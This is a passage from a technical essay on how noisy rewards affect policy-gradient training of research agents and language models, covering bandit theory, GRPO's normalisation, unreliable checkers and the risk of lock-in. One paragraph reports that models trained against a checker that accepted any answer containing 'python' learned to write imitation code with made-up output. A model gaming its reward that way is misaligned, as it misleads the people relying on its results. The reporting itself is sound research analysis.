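Each repeat run of the same idea adds less information than the one before. Ten runs of one idea give 0.46 bits about its quality, while single runs of ten ideas give 0.62 bits in total. That is only 0.062 bits per idea, which is too little to judge any of them. Picking out the best of 100 equally promising ideas takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits, so at 0.062 bits per experiment it needs at least 107 experiments. The actual number is far higher, because most of the information concerns ideas that were never going to be the best.

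### When ideas are rarely repeated

A language model that writes its ideas in plain English hardly ever proposes the same one twice and could go on proposing new ones indefinitely. Carpentier and Valko (2015) studied a version of the bandit problem that fits this case in *Simple regret for infinitely many armed bandits*. At each step the agent either reruns an idea it has already tried or draws a new one, whose true quality is a random sample from a fixed distribution called the reservoir. For a research agent, the reservoir is the distribution of true quality among the ideas the policy currently proposes, with standard deviation τ.

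The agent now has to decide how many ideas to consider. If it considers only a few, it can rank them reliably, but none may be good. Thousands of ideas would probably include an excellent one, but the agent would have too few runs to identify it.

The right balance depends on how common near-best ideas are. Carpentier and Valko assume that quality has a ceiling and that a new idea falls within ε of it with probability of about ε^β. If quality is spread evenly up to the ceiling, β = 1. Larger values of β mean that near-best ideas are rarer. After n runs the agent names one idea, and its distance from the ceiling can't shrink faster than

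- n^(−1/2) if β is below 2,
- n^(−1/β) if β is 2 or more.

Their algorithm achieves these rates up to logarithmic factors. When β is below 2, noise is the limiting factor, and halving the distance takes four times as many runs, as it does with two ideas. When β is above 2, the scarcity of good ideas is the limiting factor. At β = 4, halving the distance takes sixteen times as many runs, and reducing the spread between seeds would not improve that rate. The algorithm first tries a number of ideas that is proportional to √n when β = 1 and nearly proportional to n when β exceeds 2. It then reruns the promising ones.

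Nobody knows β for machine-learning research, and quality there may have no clear ceiling. *Pure Exploration in Infinitely-Armed Bandit Models with Fixed-Confidence* (2018) avoids the ceiling by changing the goal to finding an idea within ε of the top fraction α of the reservoir. In the running example, if quality follows a bell curve, the top tenth starts 0.38 points above the average proposal.

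Finding a good idea can take far fewer runs than finding the best one. *The True Sample Complexity of Identifying Good Arms* (Katz-Samuels and Jamieson, 2019) considers k ideas of which m are better than the rest by ε. A random sample of k/m ideas probably contains one of the good ones, so finding it takes on the order of (k/m)σ²/ε² runs. If one idea in ten is good and the advantage is 0.3 points, that is about 110 runs times a constant, whether the agent has a hundred ideas or a million.

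Proving that the idea is near the best, however, takes at least k runs, because any untried idea might be much better. With an unlimited supply of ideas, no number of runs is enough. Katz-Samuels and Jamieson illustrated the difference between finding a good option and proving that it is good in a simulation based on readers' votes for 9,061 captions in a *New Yorker* cartoon contest. A standard algorithm needed several million votes to certify a caption as within 0.32 of the best, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their own algorithm, which doesn't certify its choices, settled on good captions with several orders of magnitude fewer votes than the standard one needed to do the same, over a wide range of tolerances. The drawback is that it gives no indication of when it has succeeded. A research agent could likewise propose good recipes well before anyone can show that they are good.

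### Learning about features instead of ideas

The infinitely-many-armed model treats every new idea as a fresh draw, unrelated to the others. Real ideas have parts in common. If three recipes with a longer warm-up all do well, a fourth probably will too. The standard model of such structure is the linear bandit, in which each idea has d numerical features and its true quality is a weighted sum of them:

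μ(a) = θ₁x₁(a) + … + θ_d x_d(a).

The agent then has to learn only the d weights, however many ideas there are.

Take 20 optional changes to a training recipe, each worth some fixed amount whatever else is in the recipe. They can be combined in 2²⁰ ways, or about a million recipes. Comparing each change separately with a shared baseline, at 175 runs apiece, would take 3,675 runs. Suppose instead that every run includes about half of the changes, in a balanced pattern. For each change, half of the runs have it and half do not, so 350 runs measure all 20 effects as precisely as the earlier comparison measured one. No recipe has to appear twice. (Twenty tests at the 5% level would still produce one false alarm on average if none of the changes did anything.)

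Regret falls in the same way. A bound in the lecture notes *Bandit theory part II* (2016) grows as √(dn ln k), while the bound for unrelated ideas grows as √(kn). With 20 features (d) and a million recipes (k), the first bound is about 60 times smaller, ignoring constants.

The saving in experiments depends on the gains from separate changes roughly adding up. If two changes fix the same problem, making both helps less than the sum of their separate gains. Allowing every pair of the 20 changes to interact adds 190 weights to learn. The features also have to be the ones that affect the outcome. A neural network learns its own features, but if it groups ideas by their wording rather than by how they work, one lucky result can raise the probability of many unrelated ideas.

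Shared structure also makes some bad ideas worth running, because a recipe that is sure to score poorly may still reveal the weight of an important feature. In *The End of Optimism?*, Lattimore and Szepesvári (2016) showed that two popular families of bandit algorithms can fall short of the best possible regret in linear problems. One family picks ideas that might plausibly be the best, and the other picks each idea with the probability that it is the best. Both stop testing clearly inferior ideas before learning enough from them about the others. There is no obvious reason to expect a policy trained to repeat high-scoring ideas to do better.

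### When a small difference is worth finding

Detecting a difference of 0.01 points would take about 157,000 runs of each idea, according to the power calculation. Choosing the worse idea loses at most 0.01 points each time somebody uses the result. For a single small model, avoiding that loss doesn't justify so many runs, and a policy that never learns the difference performs almost as well.

More experiments are worth running when the choice affects a much more expensive project. A lab might test a recipe on a small model and then use it in a training run that costs thousands of times as much. If the effect carries over to the larger model, even a small improvement can cover the cost of hundreds of small experiments.

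Small differences also matter when there are many of them. Once a baseline is strong, further progress comes largely from small improvements, as it did for Gao and colleagues' agents. Suppose a recipe involves 20 separate choices like the one between A and B, each worth 0.3 points, and the effects add up. Picking the better option every time then scores 6 points more than picking the worse one every time. On average, tossing a coin for each choice gains 3 of those points, picking whichever option scores higher in a single run of each gains 3.5, and comparing averages over 61 runs of each gains 5.7. Testing the choices one at a time with 61 runs per option would take 2,440 runs, but a balanced design that varies all 20 at once needs about 122.

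## Why noise slows learning

The counts in the previous section apply to any learner that has to tell two ideas apart. Policy gradient changes the policy after every batch of experiments, even if it can't yet tell the ideas apart, and relies on the noise in the results cancelling out over many updates.

### The same average update with more scatter

A single experiment produces the update (r − b)∇log π(a). Substituting r = μ(a) + ε gives

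(μ(a) − b)∇log π(a) + ε∇log π(a).

The term with μ(a) − b is the update that a noiseless experiment would produce. The term with ε averages to zero, so the expected gradient is the same at σ = 1 as at σ = 0.

Individual updates do scatter more. The two terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add. Write G for the average squared length of ∇log π(a). The noise contributes σ²G. If the baseline b is the policy's average reward, then μ(a) − b has standard deviation τ, and the noiseless term contributes about τ²G. Averaging N experiments divides both by N:

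variance of the update ≈ (τ² + σ²)G/N.

Without noise, the variance of the agent's updates would be τ²G/N. To match that precision with noisy rewards, the agent has to run 1 + σ²/τ² times as many experiments. In the running example this is 1 + 1/0.09 ≈ 12, so a batch of 16 experiments has to grow to about 194.

The calculation assumes that the noise is independent between runs and equally large for every idea, and that good ideas don't have systematically larger or smaller gradients than bad ones. It also ignores the square of the average gradient, which is reasonable for a policy with many ideas, where any one experiment gives little information about the overall direction, but not for a policy with only two. Finally, it assumes that the baseline doesn't include the noise in the run's own result. GRPO's group mean does include it, but this only shrinks the average update by a fraction 1/G,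 where G is the group size. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation is a more serious departure, because the divisor depends on the same noisy results.

The factor of 12 grows as the policy concentrates on similar ideas during training, because τ falls while σ stays the same. At τ = 0.1, the same precision takes 101 times as many experiments as it would without noise.

### The average path with two ideas

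A policy that chooses only between A and B is simple enough to follow all the way. Let p be the probability of the better idea, A, and let Z = θ(A) − θ(B) be the difference between the two scores, or logits, so that p = 1/(1 + e^(−Z)). By the softmax update rule, a run of A raises Z by 2η(1 − p)(r − b), and a run of B lowers it by 2ηp(r − b). The policy runs A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p, so the average change in Z per experiment is

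2ηp(1 − p)(μ(A) − b) − 2ηp(1 − p)(μ(B) − b) = 2ηΔp(1 − p).

The baseline cancels out of the drift. The drift is fastest at p = 50% and shrinks toward zero as p approaches 0% or 100%, because the policy then rarely runs the unlikely idea and barely changes when it runs the likely one.

If each step is small, Z follows a smooth curve on average, with dZ/dt = 2ηΔp(1 − p), where t counts experiments. Because 1/(p(1 − p)) = 2 + e^Z + e^(−Z), integrating from an even start gives

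t = (Z + sinh Z)/(ηΔ), where sinh Z = (e^Z − e^(−Z))/2.

At p = 95%, Z = ln 19 ≈ 2.94 and sinh Z ≈ 9.47, so the path takes about 12.4/(ηΔ) experiments, or about 276 with a learning rate of η = 0.15 and Δ = 0.3.

| Probability of choosing A | Experiments needed from 50% |
|---|---|
| 75% | 54 |
| 90% | 148 |
| 95% | 276 |
| 99% | 1,202 |

Near the end, each halving of the remaining probability of B about doubles the total number of experiments. The curve is also symmetric, so a policy that rarely proposes a good idea is slow to learn to choose it, even when luck plays no part. If the policy starts out choosing A 5% of the time, it needs 276 experiments to reach 50%, and if it starts at 1%, it needs 1,202.

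Mean-zero noise slows learning by limiting how high the learning rate can go. At a fixed learning rate, it doesn't slow the average path, so the seed spread σ doesn't appear in these formulas.

Starting from p = 50%, each experiment moves Z by ηΔ/2 on average, plus a random amount with standard deviation ησ. After t experiments, the drift adds up to ηΔt/2, and the random part has a standard deviation of about ησ√t. The two are equal at t = 4σ²/Δ², which is 44 experiments in the running example. This number doesn't depend on η, but the standard deviation of the random part at that point does. It is about 2ησ²/Δ, which equals 1 at η = 0.15, enough to move the policy from 50% to 73% or 27%.

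If σ doubles, η must fall to a quarter of its value to keep the distance at 1, and the average path then takes four times as long. The largest learning rate that keeps the distance within 1 is Δ/(2σ²), and at that rate the average path takes 24.8σ²/Δ² experiments to reach 95%. The number of runs in a direct test depended on the same ratio, σ²/Δ². The limit of 1 is arbitrary and fairly loose, since individual runs at η = 0.15 still stray widely from the average path. Even with this loose limit, the average path takes 276 experiments to reach 95%, more than double the 122 needed to pick the better idea 95% of the time by comparing averages.

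### An unreliable checker

Most research on noisy rewards in language-model training concerns rewards of 0 or 1 from an automatic checker. Rad and colleagues worked out the average path for this case. Their checker accepts a right answer with probability TPR, the true-positive rate, and a wrong one with probability FPR, the false-positive rate. The difference is Youden's index,

J = TPR − FPR,

which is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that ignores the answer. Since a right answer earns TPR on average and a wrong one earns FPR, J is simply the true effect Δ between right and wrong answers.

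With p as the probability of a right answer, their equation of motion for GRPO is

dp/dt = ηJp²(1 − p)²/s,

where s is the standard deviation of the rewards and t counts updates. In the two-idea model, p changes at the rate 2ηΔp²(1 − p)², which has the same form apart from GRPO's division by s. The factor of 2 comes from having a separate score for each option. Rad and colleagues also cover K right and M wrong ways of answering, each with its own score. The factor is then 2 if the policy uses only one way of each kind and 1/K + 1/M if it spreads its choices evenly. With ten of each, learning starts at a tenth of the speed.

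Right answers take over when J is positive, and wrong answers take over when it is negative. There is no drift when J is exactly zero. According to Rad and colleagues, noise delays the policy when J is positive but doesn't change where it ends up. They estimate that J = 0.5 roughly doubles the number of updates needed.

That estimate holds only early in training. With a perfect checker, s shrinks as nearly all the answers become right, and dividing by s speeds up the end of training. If the checker rejects some right answers, s stays large, which limits this speedup. By their equation, training with a checker that errs 25% of the time in each direction takes about twice as long as with a perfect checker to go from 50% to 75% accuracy, and nearly five times as long to go from 50% to 99%.

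They tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to write Python programs for a training set of 10,239 problems. Each update compared eight programs per problem, and they chose at random, for each program, whether to falsify its verdict. They ran each setting five times, with 1,410 updates per run. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

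| J | False positives | False negatives | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The change of direction at J = 0 is clear. The claim about the eventual outcome remains untested, because accuracy was still rising when training stopped, and the noisier runs ended at lower accuracy. The collapse at J = −0.1 is also far faster than the equation suggests, since it predicts weaker drift there than at J = 0.3. Rad and colleagues suspect that failing models wrote longer answers, which exceeded the length limit and got zero reward even when they were on the right track.

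The equation can explain why the two rows at J = 0.3 differ. At an accuracy of 12.8%, a checker with many false negatives rewards few answers of any kind, so s is small and GRPO scales up the updates. The predicted speed is more than twice that of the checker with many false positives.

An average path omits the variation between runs. Rad and colleagues note that a finite group of answers moves the policy at random, much as chance changes gene frequencies in a small population, and that these fluctuations shrink only with the square root of the group size. Their main equation leaves out the fluctuations. Omitting them may do little harm when training uses eight easily generated answers to each of thousands of problems, but a research agent has far fewer experiments over which they can cancel.

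### A weaker signal against a fixed penalty

Many training recipes subtract a penalty from the reward to keep the policy close to the starting model. The penalty is usually β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, and under it a weaker signal does change the end point. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, proved this for checkers with a false-positive rate ρ⁺ and a false-negative rate ρ⁻. The errors multiply the expected gradient of Dr. GRPO, the variant without the division, by

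1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻,

which is J again. For GRPO itself there is a further factor, the ratio of the clean to the noisy standard deviation.

Training stops improving the policy when the pull of the reward balances the penalty. From their recursion, this happens when

ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)) + J/(βs),

where p₀ is the starting model's success rate. A smaller J means a smaller gain over the starting model, however long training lasts. Take β = 0.25 and p₀ = 50%, and leave out the division by s. A perfect checker then brings the policy to 98%, and one with J = 0.5 brings it to 88%.

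Seed noise has a milder effect here. It doesn't change Δ, so it moves the balance point only with the division. In that case, the noise widens the spread of rewards, which reduces the effect of every real difference, and the policy settles closer to where it began.

El Mansouri and colleagues propose estimating the false-positive rate ρ⁺ and the false-negative rate ρ⁻, then subtracting ρ⁺ from each reward and dividing the result by 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. The subtraction has no effect on learning because the baseline shifts by the same amount. The division restores the size of the signal but magnifies the noise by the same factor, so it adds no information about which answers are right, though it does keep the penalty from outweighing the reward. With 40% false positives and 50% false negatives, the correction raised the accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, from 48.4% to 56.3%,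 compared with 74.3% for clean rewards. A reward with mean-zero seed noise already has the right average and doesn't need this correction.

### Two experiments with opposite conclusions

Experiments have reached very different conclusions about how much noise training can tolerate. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each. Each time a problem came up, the model wrote a group of 16 programs. In the main experiment, the researchers randomly chose each time whether to invert every test result for the whole group.

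Clean training reached an average validation score of 0.890, where 1 means passing every test. Inverting up to 20% of groups lowered the score by less than one point out of 100, and inverting 30% lowered it by two. These losses are smaller than the uncertainty, since the 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Losses then grew faster, reaching 8 points at 40% and 30 points at 50% when measured by each run's best score.

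A whole-group inversion reverses the sign of every advantage in the group, so if it happens with probability q, each response's average advantage is (1 − 2q) times its clean value. This factor is positive until q reaches 50%. Even at 50%, the model's score rose from 0.487 to 0.599, because Plesner and colleagues never inverted the penalty for failing to produce a code block.

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) corrupted the answer key instead, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on math problems whose key gave one of the model's own wrong answers. Earlier work had used the same data and reported that models learned almost as well from wrong keys as from right ones. Zhu and Kang rechecked the data with a stronger model and by hand, and excluded 16.4% of it, mostly because the supposedly wrong answers were right.

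When every answer key was wrong, accuracy was 8.5 to 10 points lower than after training with correct keys, depending on the benchmark, and no better than after rewarding the answer's format alone. When 10% of the keys were wrong, accuracy was 1.5 points lower. A second test used human mistakes in BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, where 372 of the 600 examples checked had errors. Five models trained on the uncorrected examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than the same models trained on the corrected ones.

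| Study | Policy and task | Error | Redrawn each time? | Loss against clean training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, Python | Inverts 20% of groups | Yes | under 1 point |
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, Python | Inverts 40% of groups | Yes | 8.3 points (best scores) |
| Rad and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, Python | 20% false positives, 10% false negatives | Yes | 2.2 points |
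| El Mansouri and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, math | 30% false positives, 40% false negatives | Yes | 0.2 points |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, math | 30% false positives, 40% false negatives | Yes | 27.4 points |
| Zhu and Kang | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, math | 10% of keys wrong | No | 1.5 points |
| Zhu and Kang | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, math | All keys wrong | No | 9.8 points |
| Zhu and Kang | Five models, database queries | 62% of examples wrong | No | 5.7 to 12.1 points |

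### Errors that repeat

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, attributes most of this disagreement to the type of error. It separates random errors from systematic ones, a distinction taken from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026). A random error depends only on whether the answer is right. A systematic error depends on the question or the wording of the answer, so a policy can learn to trigger or avoid it.

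Egashira and colleagues compared random and systematic checker errors on sums of decimal numbers. Random flips mostly delayed learning. Rejecting right answers in a particular format also mostly delayed it, because the models learned to use another format. Systematic false positives were more harmful. When the checker accepted any answer close to the right one, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 updates, and accuracy stalled because almost every answer received the full reward. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", the models learned to write imitation code with made-up output. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after clean training, according to Gupta and Joshi. Few answers contained the word at the start, so the initial error rate did not predict this drop.

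Youden's index (J) helps explain why repetition matters if it is calculated separately for each question. When the checker inverts 20% of groups at random, every question has J = 0.6. Plesner and colleagues' model was trained on each problem about 33 times over 260 updates, with new random errors each time, so most of the errors cancelled. Errors from a wrong answer key don't cancel, because the checker rejects the right answer and accepts a wrong one in every pass through the data, which makes J negative for that question. Averaging J over all questions hides this difference. If half the keys are wrong, training pulls the model towards right answers on half of the questions and towards its own mistakes on the rest.

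This also explains why corrections based on average error rates failed on Zhu and Kang's data. Even when they gave one such method the true noise rates, it did not consistently outperform GRPO. The model received 149% more reward on the wrong keys than on the right ones because the wrong keys contained mistakes it already tended to make.

The distinction doesn't explain everything, though. El Mansouri and colleagues used random flips and still saw losses of up to 31 points. Their training setup had a fixed penalty and a fixed number of passes, and it lacked clipping, the usual limit on how far one update can change the probability of an answer. Gupta and Joshi note that restoring clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test. The effect of noise also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a math benchmark with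 the rewards of 40% of questions flipped, against 75.9% without noise, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped. The equation of motion predicts only slower learning at 30%, since J is still 0.4.

Results on Qwen models also call for some caution. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which completely random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on that benchmark by 21 points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, but one explanation is that the model's training data included the test problems. When a Qwen model improves under noisy rewards, part of the improvement may therefore come from something other than the rewards.

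### What kind of error seed noise is

Seed noise is random in Egashira and colleagues' sense. Each run draws new noise, and under the honest-agent assumption, no wording or choice of idea makes a favorable draw more likely. The policy cannot learn to exploit this noise, so the destructive results with wrong answer keys are a poor guide to the effects of seed noise.

The mild results with inverted groups understate the harm from seed noise, which affects each experiment separately. Plesner and colleagues also tried flipping the results of individual programs. At a rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 for inverting whole groups and 0.900 for clean training, though with only two runs. One likely reason is that a group of 16 correct programs gives no update when all its results are right or all are inverted. Flipping results individually makes some programs look worse than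 others in about four such groups out of five, and the policy then learns from a difference that doesn't exist. Seed noise also creates false differences between equally good ideas.

Noise in research outcomes can also be much stronger than the noise in most of these experiments. Suppose a checker errs equally often in both directions, independently for each answer. If the average rewards of right and wrong answers differ by J, the rewards for either kind of answer have a standard deviation of √(1 − J²)/2. At a 20% error rate, the ratio of the gap to the standard deviation is 1.5, similar to that of the speedrun's attention correction at equal time. At 40% it is 0.41. The checker would have to be wrong about 43% of the time to match the running example's ratio of 0.3. The closest of these experiments is El Mansouri and colleagues' test with the heaviest noise, where the ratio was about 0.2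 and the noise lowered their two models' scores by 26 and 31 points.

Some practices turn seed noise into a systematic error. If every experiment uses the same seed on hardware that reproduces results exactly, rerunning an idea gives the same result, so an idea that happened to suit the seed gets too high a reward every time. Storing and reusing each idea's first result has the same effect. More training then strengthens the preference for the lucky idea, as it did with Zhu and Kang's wrong keys.

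The experiments in which training worked despite random errors also had a lot of data to average those errors over. Each of Rad and colleagues' runs graded about 164,000 programs. Running that many nanoGPT experiments on one eight-GPU machine, at 25 minutes each, would take nearly eight years.

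## How a lucky result can settle the policy on a worse choice

Each policy-gradient update changes which experiments the policy runs next, so a few lucky results from a worse choice can keep it from trying the experiments that would have corrected the error.

In the running example, the learning rate is η = 0.3 and the policy starts by proposing A and B equally often. If it runs B and draws a seed worth 2 extra points, which happens about once in 44 runs, the reward exceeds the policy's average by 1.85 points and A's probability falls from 50% to 36%. On the average path, A then takes about 13 experiments to return to 50%. If a second equally lucky run of B comes before any recovery, A falls to 28% and takes about 23 experiments to return.

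The second result moves the scores less than the first did, because softmax updates shrink as the policy becomes one-sided. Recovery also slows, and the average path from a 5% probability of choosing A back to 50% takes 138 experiments. Even when A runs, it scores below the policy's average 39% of the time, which lowers its probability further.

### Dividing by the spread of a group

GRPO's updates have a fixed overall size, however small the differences between ideas. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so the squared advantages of G runs always add up to G − 1 (or to G if the program skips the usual small-sample correction, as in the earlier example with advantages of −1 and +1). When eight ideas are equally good, luck alone determines the direction of the update, yet the update is as large as it would be for eight ideas of very different quality.

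Within a single group, the division scales signal and noise equally. In the running example, true quality accounts for about 8% of the variance both before and after dividing. If a task has one prompt and σ is much larger than τ, dividing is much like changing the learning rate by a constant factor. For example, if the nanoGPT task were as noisy as the speedrun, its rewards would have a seed spread of about 0.00013, and dividing by that would multiply every difference in reward by about 7,600.

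Failed runs change the factor. When one run in a group of eight fails and gets zero reward, its advantage is −2.47, and each of the other seven gets about +0.35, whether its idea was good or mediocre. In such a group, lowering the loss by 0.002 adds only about 0.002 to an idea's advantage. In a group without failures, the same improvement adds about 1.4, and the effect of ordinary seed luck is larger by the same factor, roughly 800.

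With several prompts, the division also changes how much each one counts, and Liu and colleagues objected to it for this reason. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extend the objection to noisy rewards, where even a prompt whose answers are all about equally good contributes a full-size update that is mostly noise.

Li and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 10,000 real chatbot prompts, using rewards from a network that predicts how much people will like an answer. Removing the division raised the model's win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark and from 61.1% to 68.1% on a set of creative-writing prompts. It made little difference on math problems with exact right-or-wrong grades. The test is only indirect evidence about seed noise, because they trained one model per setting and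 a reward network normally gives the same answer the same score every time, so its errors repeat.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, studied rewards in which the luck is redrawn. Their model recommends films to Reddit users, whose requests get replies from 5.3 people on average. The existing training method scores the model's lists against one randomly drawn reply, and that draw accounted for 85% of the variance in the advantages. Averaging over all the replies removes this luck but makes the rewards fractional, and GRPO's division can then give one person's reply too much weight. If 40 people replied, a list with a film that only one of them named can get the same advantage as a list with a film that all 40 named.

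One of their training runs with averaged rewards diverged after about 850 steps. But with list lengths under control, a 2-billion-parameter model trained stably, and dividing by each group's standard deviation even helped. Rewards of 0 or 1 avoid most of the inflation, because among groups of eight whose rewards aren't all the same, the largest possible standard deviation is only 1.51 times the smallest. Continuous rewards such as accuracy or loss have no such limit.

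Leaving out the division has a drawback of its own. In Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), *RAGEN-2*, a study of language models that act over several turns, the reward part of the gradient for one prompt can be no larger than

C · √(variance of the prompt's rewards),

where C is a constant and the advantages are rewards minus the group mean. When all attempts at a prompt earn nearly the same reward, this part fades. The penalty for leaving the starting model and the bonus for varied output don't fade, so they take over the update. Sorting prompts by reward variance confirmed the pattern. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, training on the quarter of prompts with the highest variance gave a success rate of 21.1%, against 11.0% for the lowest quarter.

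High variance is a good guide to signal only when the variance comes from the policy's choices. Wang and colleagues made FrozenLake, a game of crossing slippery ice, increasingly random. Selecting high-variance prompts helped at up to 50% randomness but gave no benefit at 80% to 100%. In the running example, 92% of the variance is seed noise, so a wide spread of rewards within a group is mostly due to luck.

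### When the division changes the average direction

Noise combined with the division can also make the average update point the wrong way. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to predict the probability of a yes/no outcome. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, which is highest on average when the model predicts the true probability. But in a simulation with 20 categories of question, GRPO pushed every prediction to 1% or 99%, the lowest and highest values available. GRPO without the division learned the true probabilities.

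For example, suppose an event has a true probability of 70%, and the policy makes a group of two predictions, 70% and 90%. If the event happens, the 90% prediction scores higher by 0.25. If it doesn't, the 70% prediction scores higher by 1.10. On average, the 70% prediction scores higher by 0.15. But the division makes the two margins equal, so the 90% prediction comes out ahead on average because it scores higher seven times out of ten.

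The same thing happened with real experiments. Bereket and Leskovec trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether switching off a gene would strongly affect a cell. Its predicted probabilities were off by 29 percentage points on average with the division, and about 4 without it. Accuracy hardly differed, because overconfidence doesn't change which outcome gets the higher probability.

In a comparison of two ideas, skewed seed noise can cause this bias, but symmetric noise doesn't. Suppose B beats A by 0.1 points in 80% of runs and falls 2 points short in the other 20%, perhaps because training sometimes becomes unstable. B is worse by 0.32 points on average, but GRPO favours it in 80% of groups that contain one run of each idea. Larger groups reduce the bias if the noise is independent across runs, because the standard deviation then depends less on any one result. They don't remove it in Bereket and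 Leskovec's setting, where a single outcome determines the rewards of the whole group.

### The chance of lock-in with two ideas

Lock-in means that the policy becomes nearly certain of a worse idea and almost stops trying the better one. Its probability follows from adding noise to the average path. Lattimore's diffusion analysis approximates policy gradient by a continuous random walk. The difference Z between the two ideas' scores keeps its average drift of 2ηΔp(1 − p) per experiment, where p is again the probability of A, and the noise adds a variance of

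4η²σ²p(1 − p).

Both shrink by the same factor as the policy becomes one-sided, so the balance between drift and luck stays the same.

Let c = Δ/(ησ²). With this choice of c, the average value of e^(−cZ) stays constant, because the drift lowers it exactly as fast as the noise raises it. From an even start, that average is 1. Now follow the walk until either idea reaches 95%, which happens at Z = ln 19 for A and Z = −ln 19 for B. If x is the chance that B gets there first, then

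x · 19^c + (1 − x) · 19^(−c) = 1,

and solving for x gives

chance of lock-in = 1/(1 + 19^(Δ/(ησ²))).

For the running example, the trade-off between speed and safety looks like this:

| Learning rate η | Chance of reaching 95% on B first | Experiments to 95% on A along the average path |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 1 in 47 million | 827 |
| 0.15 | 0.3% | 276 |
| 0.3 | 5% | 138 |
| 0.6 | 19% | 69 |
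| 1 | 29% | 41 |

The formula assumes small steps, so the last rows are rough estimates. At η = 1, a single typical result moves the policy from 50% to 73% or 27%.

The noise is squared in the exponent, so doubling σ at η = 0.15 raises the risk from 0.3% to 19%. GRPO's division by the standard deviation rescales the rewards to a spread of about 1, so the exponent becomes roughly Δ/(ησ). The risk then depends on the signal-to-noise ratio Δ/σ and the learning rate η, but not on the reward's units.

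A policy that rarely proposes the better choice, A, at the start is also more likely to settle on the worse one through bad luck. If the policy initially proposes A only 25% of the time, the risk rises to 2.5% at η = 0.15 and to 16% at η = 0.3.

### Baselines and committal behaviour

These figures assume a baseline close to the policy's average reward. With a poor baseline, a policy can lock onto one idea even if the rewards contain no noise. With accuracies near 70, no baseline and η = 0.15, one update raises the probability of the first idea the policy tries from 50% to 99.997%.

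Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the effect in *Beyond variance reduction*, using two options whose rewards are always 1 and 0. They used natural policy gradient, a variant that divides each update by the probability of the chosen option. With a baseline of −1, both rewards exceed the baseline, so whichever option the policy picks becomes more likely. In 100 runs of 200 steps, the share that settled on the worse option rose from 5% to 14% to 22% as the step size grew. Chung and colleagues describe a vicious cycle in which a bad update leads to worse choices, which lead to more bad updates.

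They also showed that the variance of the updates doesn't explain this behaviour. Moving the baseline the same distance above or below its minimum-variance value gives equal variance but different results. A low baseline makes the policy settle on actions it has already tried, while a high one makes those actions less likely, so the policy explores more. With three options that gave rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, the policy sometimes settled on the 0.7 option under the minimum-variance baseline, but always reached the best option under another baseline with higher variance.

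GRPO avoids the worst of this problem by subtracting the group's mean reward. If every run in a group used the same idea, the advantages would sum to zero and, in the simple softmax model, the runs' updates would cancel, so repeating an idea cannot by itself make it more likely. Noise can still make a mediocre idea more likely when the group contains other ideas, because a lucky run of it then scores above the mean.

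Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, defined the committal rate, which measures how quickly a method commits to an option. It is the largest α for which the remaining probability, 1 − π(a), shrinks at least as fast as 1/t^α when the policy picks the same option a at every step t. They proved that a method is guaranteed to find the best option only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every worse option.

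The chance of picking action a at every step is the product of π(a) over all steps. If 1 − π(a) equals 1/t from the second step on, this product is zero, so the policy is sure to try something else eventually. If 1 − π(a) equals 1/t² instead, the product is 1/2, so half of all runs never try anything else.

Ordinary softmax policy gradient has a committal rate of exactly 1. Natural policy gradient and a variant that rescales every gradient to the same length have infinite committal rates, and both can fail permanently. They look attractive because they converge exponentially fast when the gradient has no noise. Mei and colleagues proved that, within a broad class of methods, a method that is sure to find the best option can't approach it faster than 1/t, and a faster one sometimes gets stuck.

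A low committal rate doesn't guarantee that a method learns, since a method that never updates has a rate of zero. The analysis also assumes noiseless rewards, so the only randomness is in which options the policy tries. It therefore shows that lock-in doesn't require noisy rewards, but it doesn't measure the added effect of noise.

### Certain to converge, but too late

*Small steps no more* (2025) proves that softmax policy gradient finds the best option with probability 1 at any constant learning rate, even with noisy rewards. The proof assumes bounded rewards, a finite number of options and no ties between their averages. It relies on the fact that each further success of a raises its score less as π(a) approaches 1, so the policy never stops trying alternatives to a. Over an unlimited number of trials, the true differences in average reward outweigh the accumulated luck.

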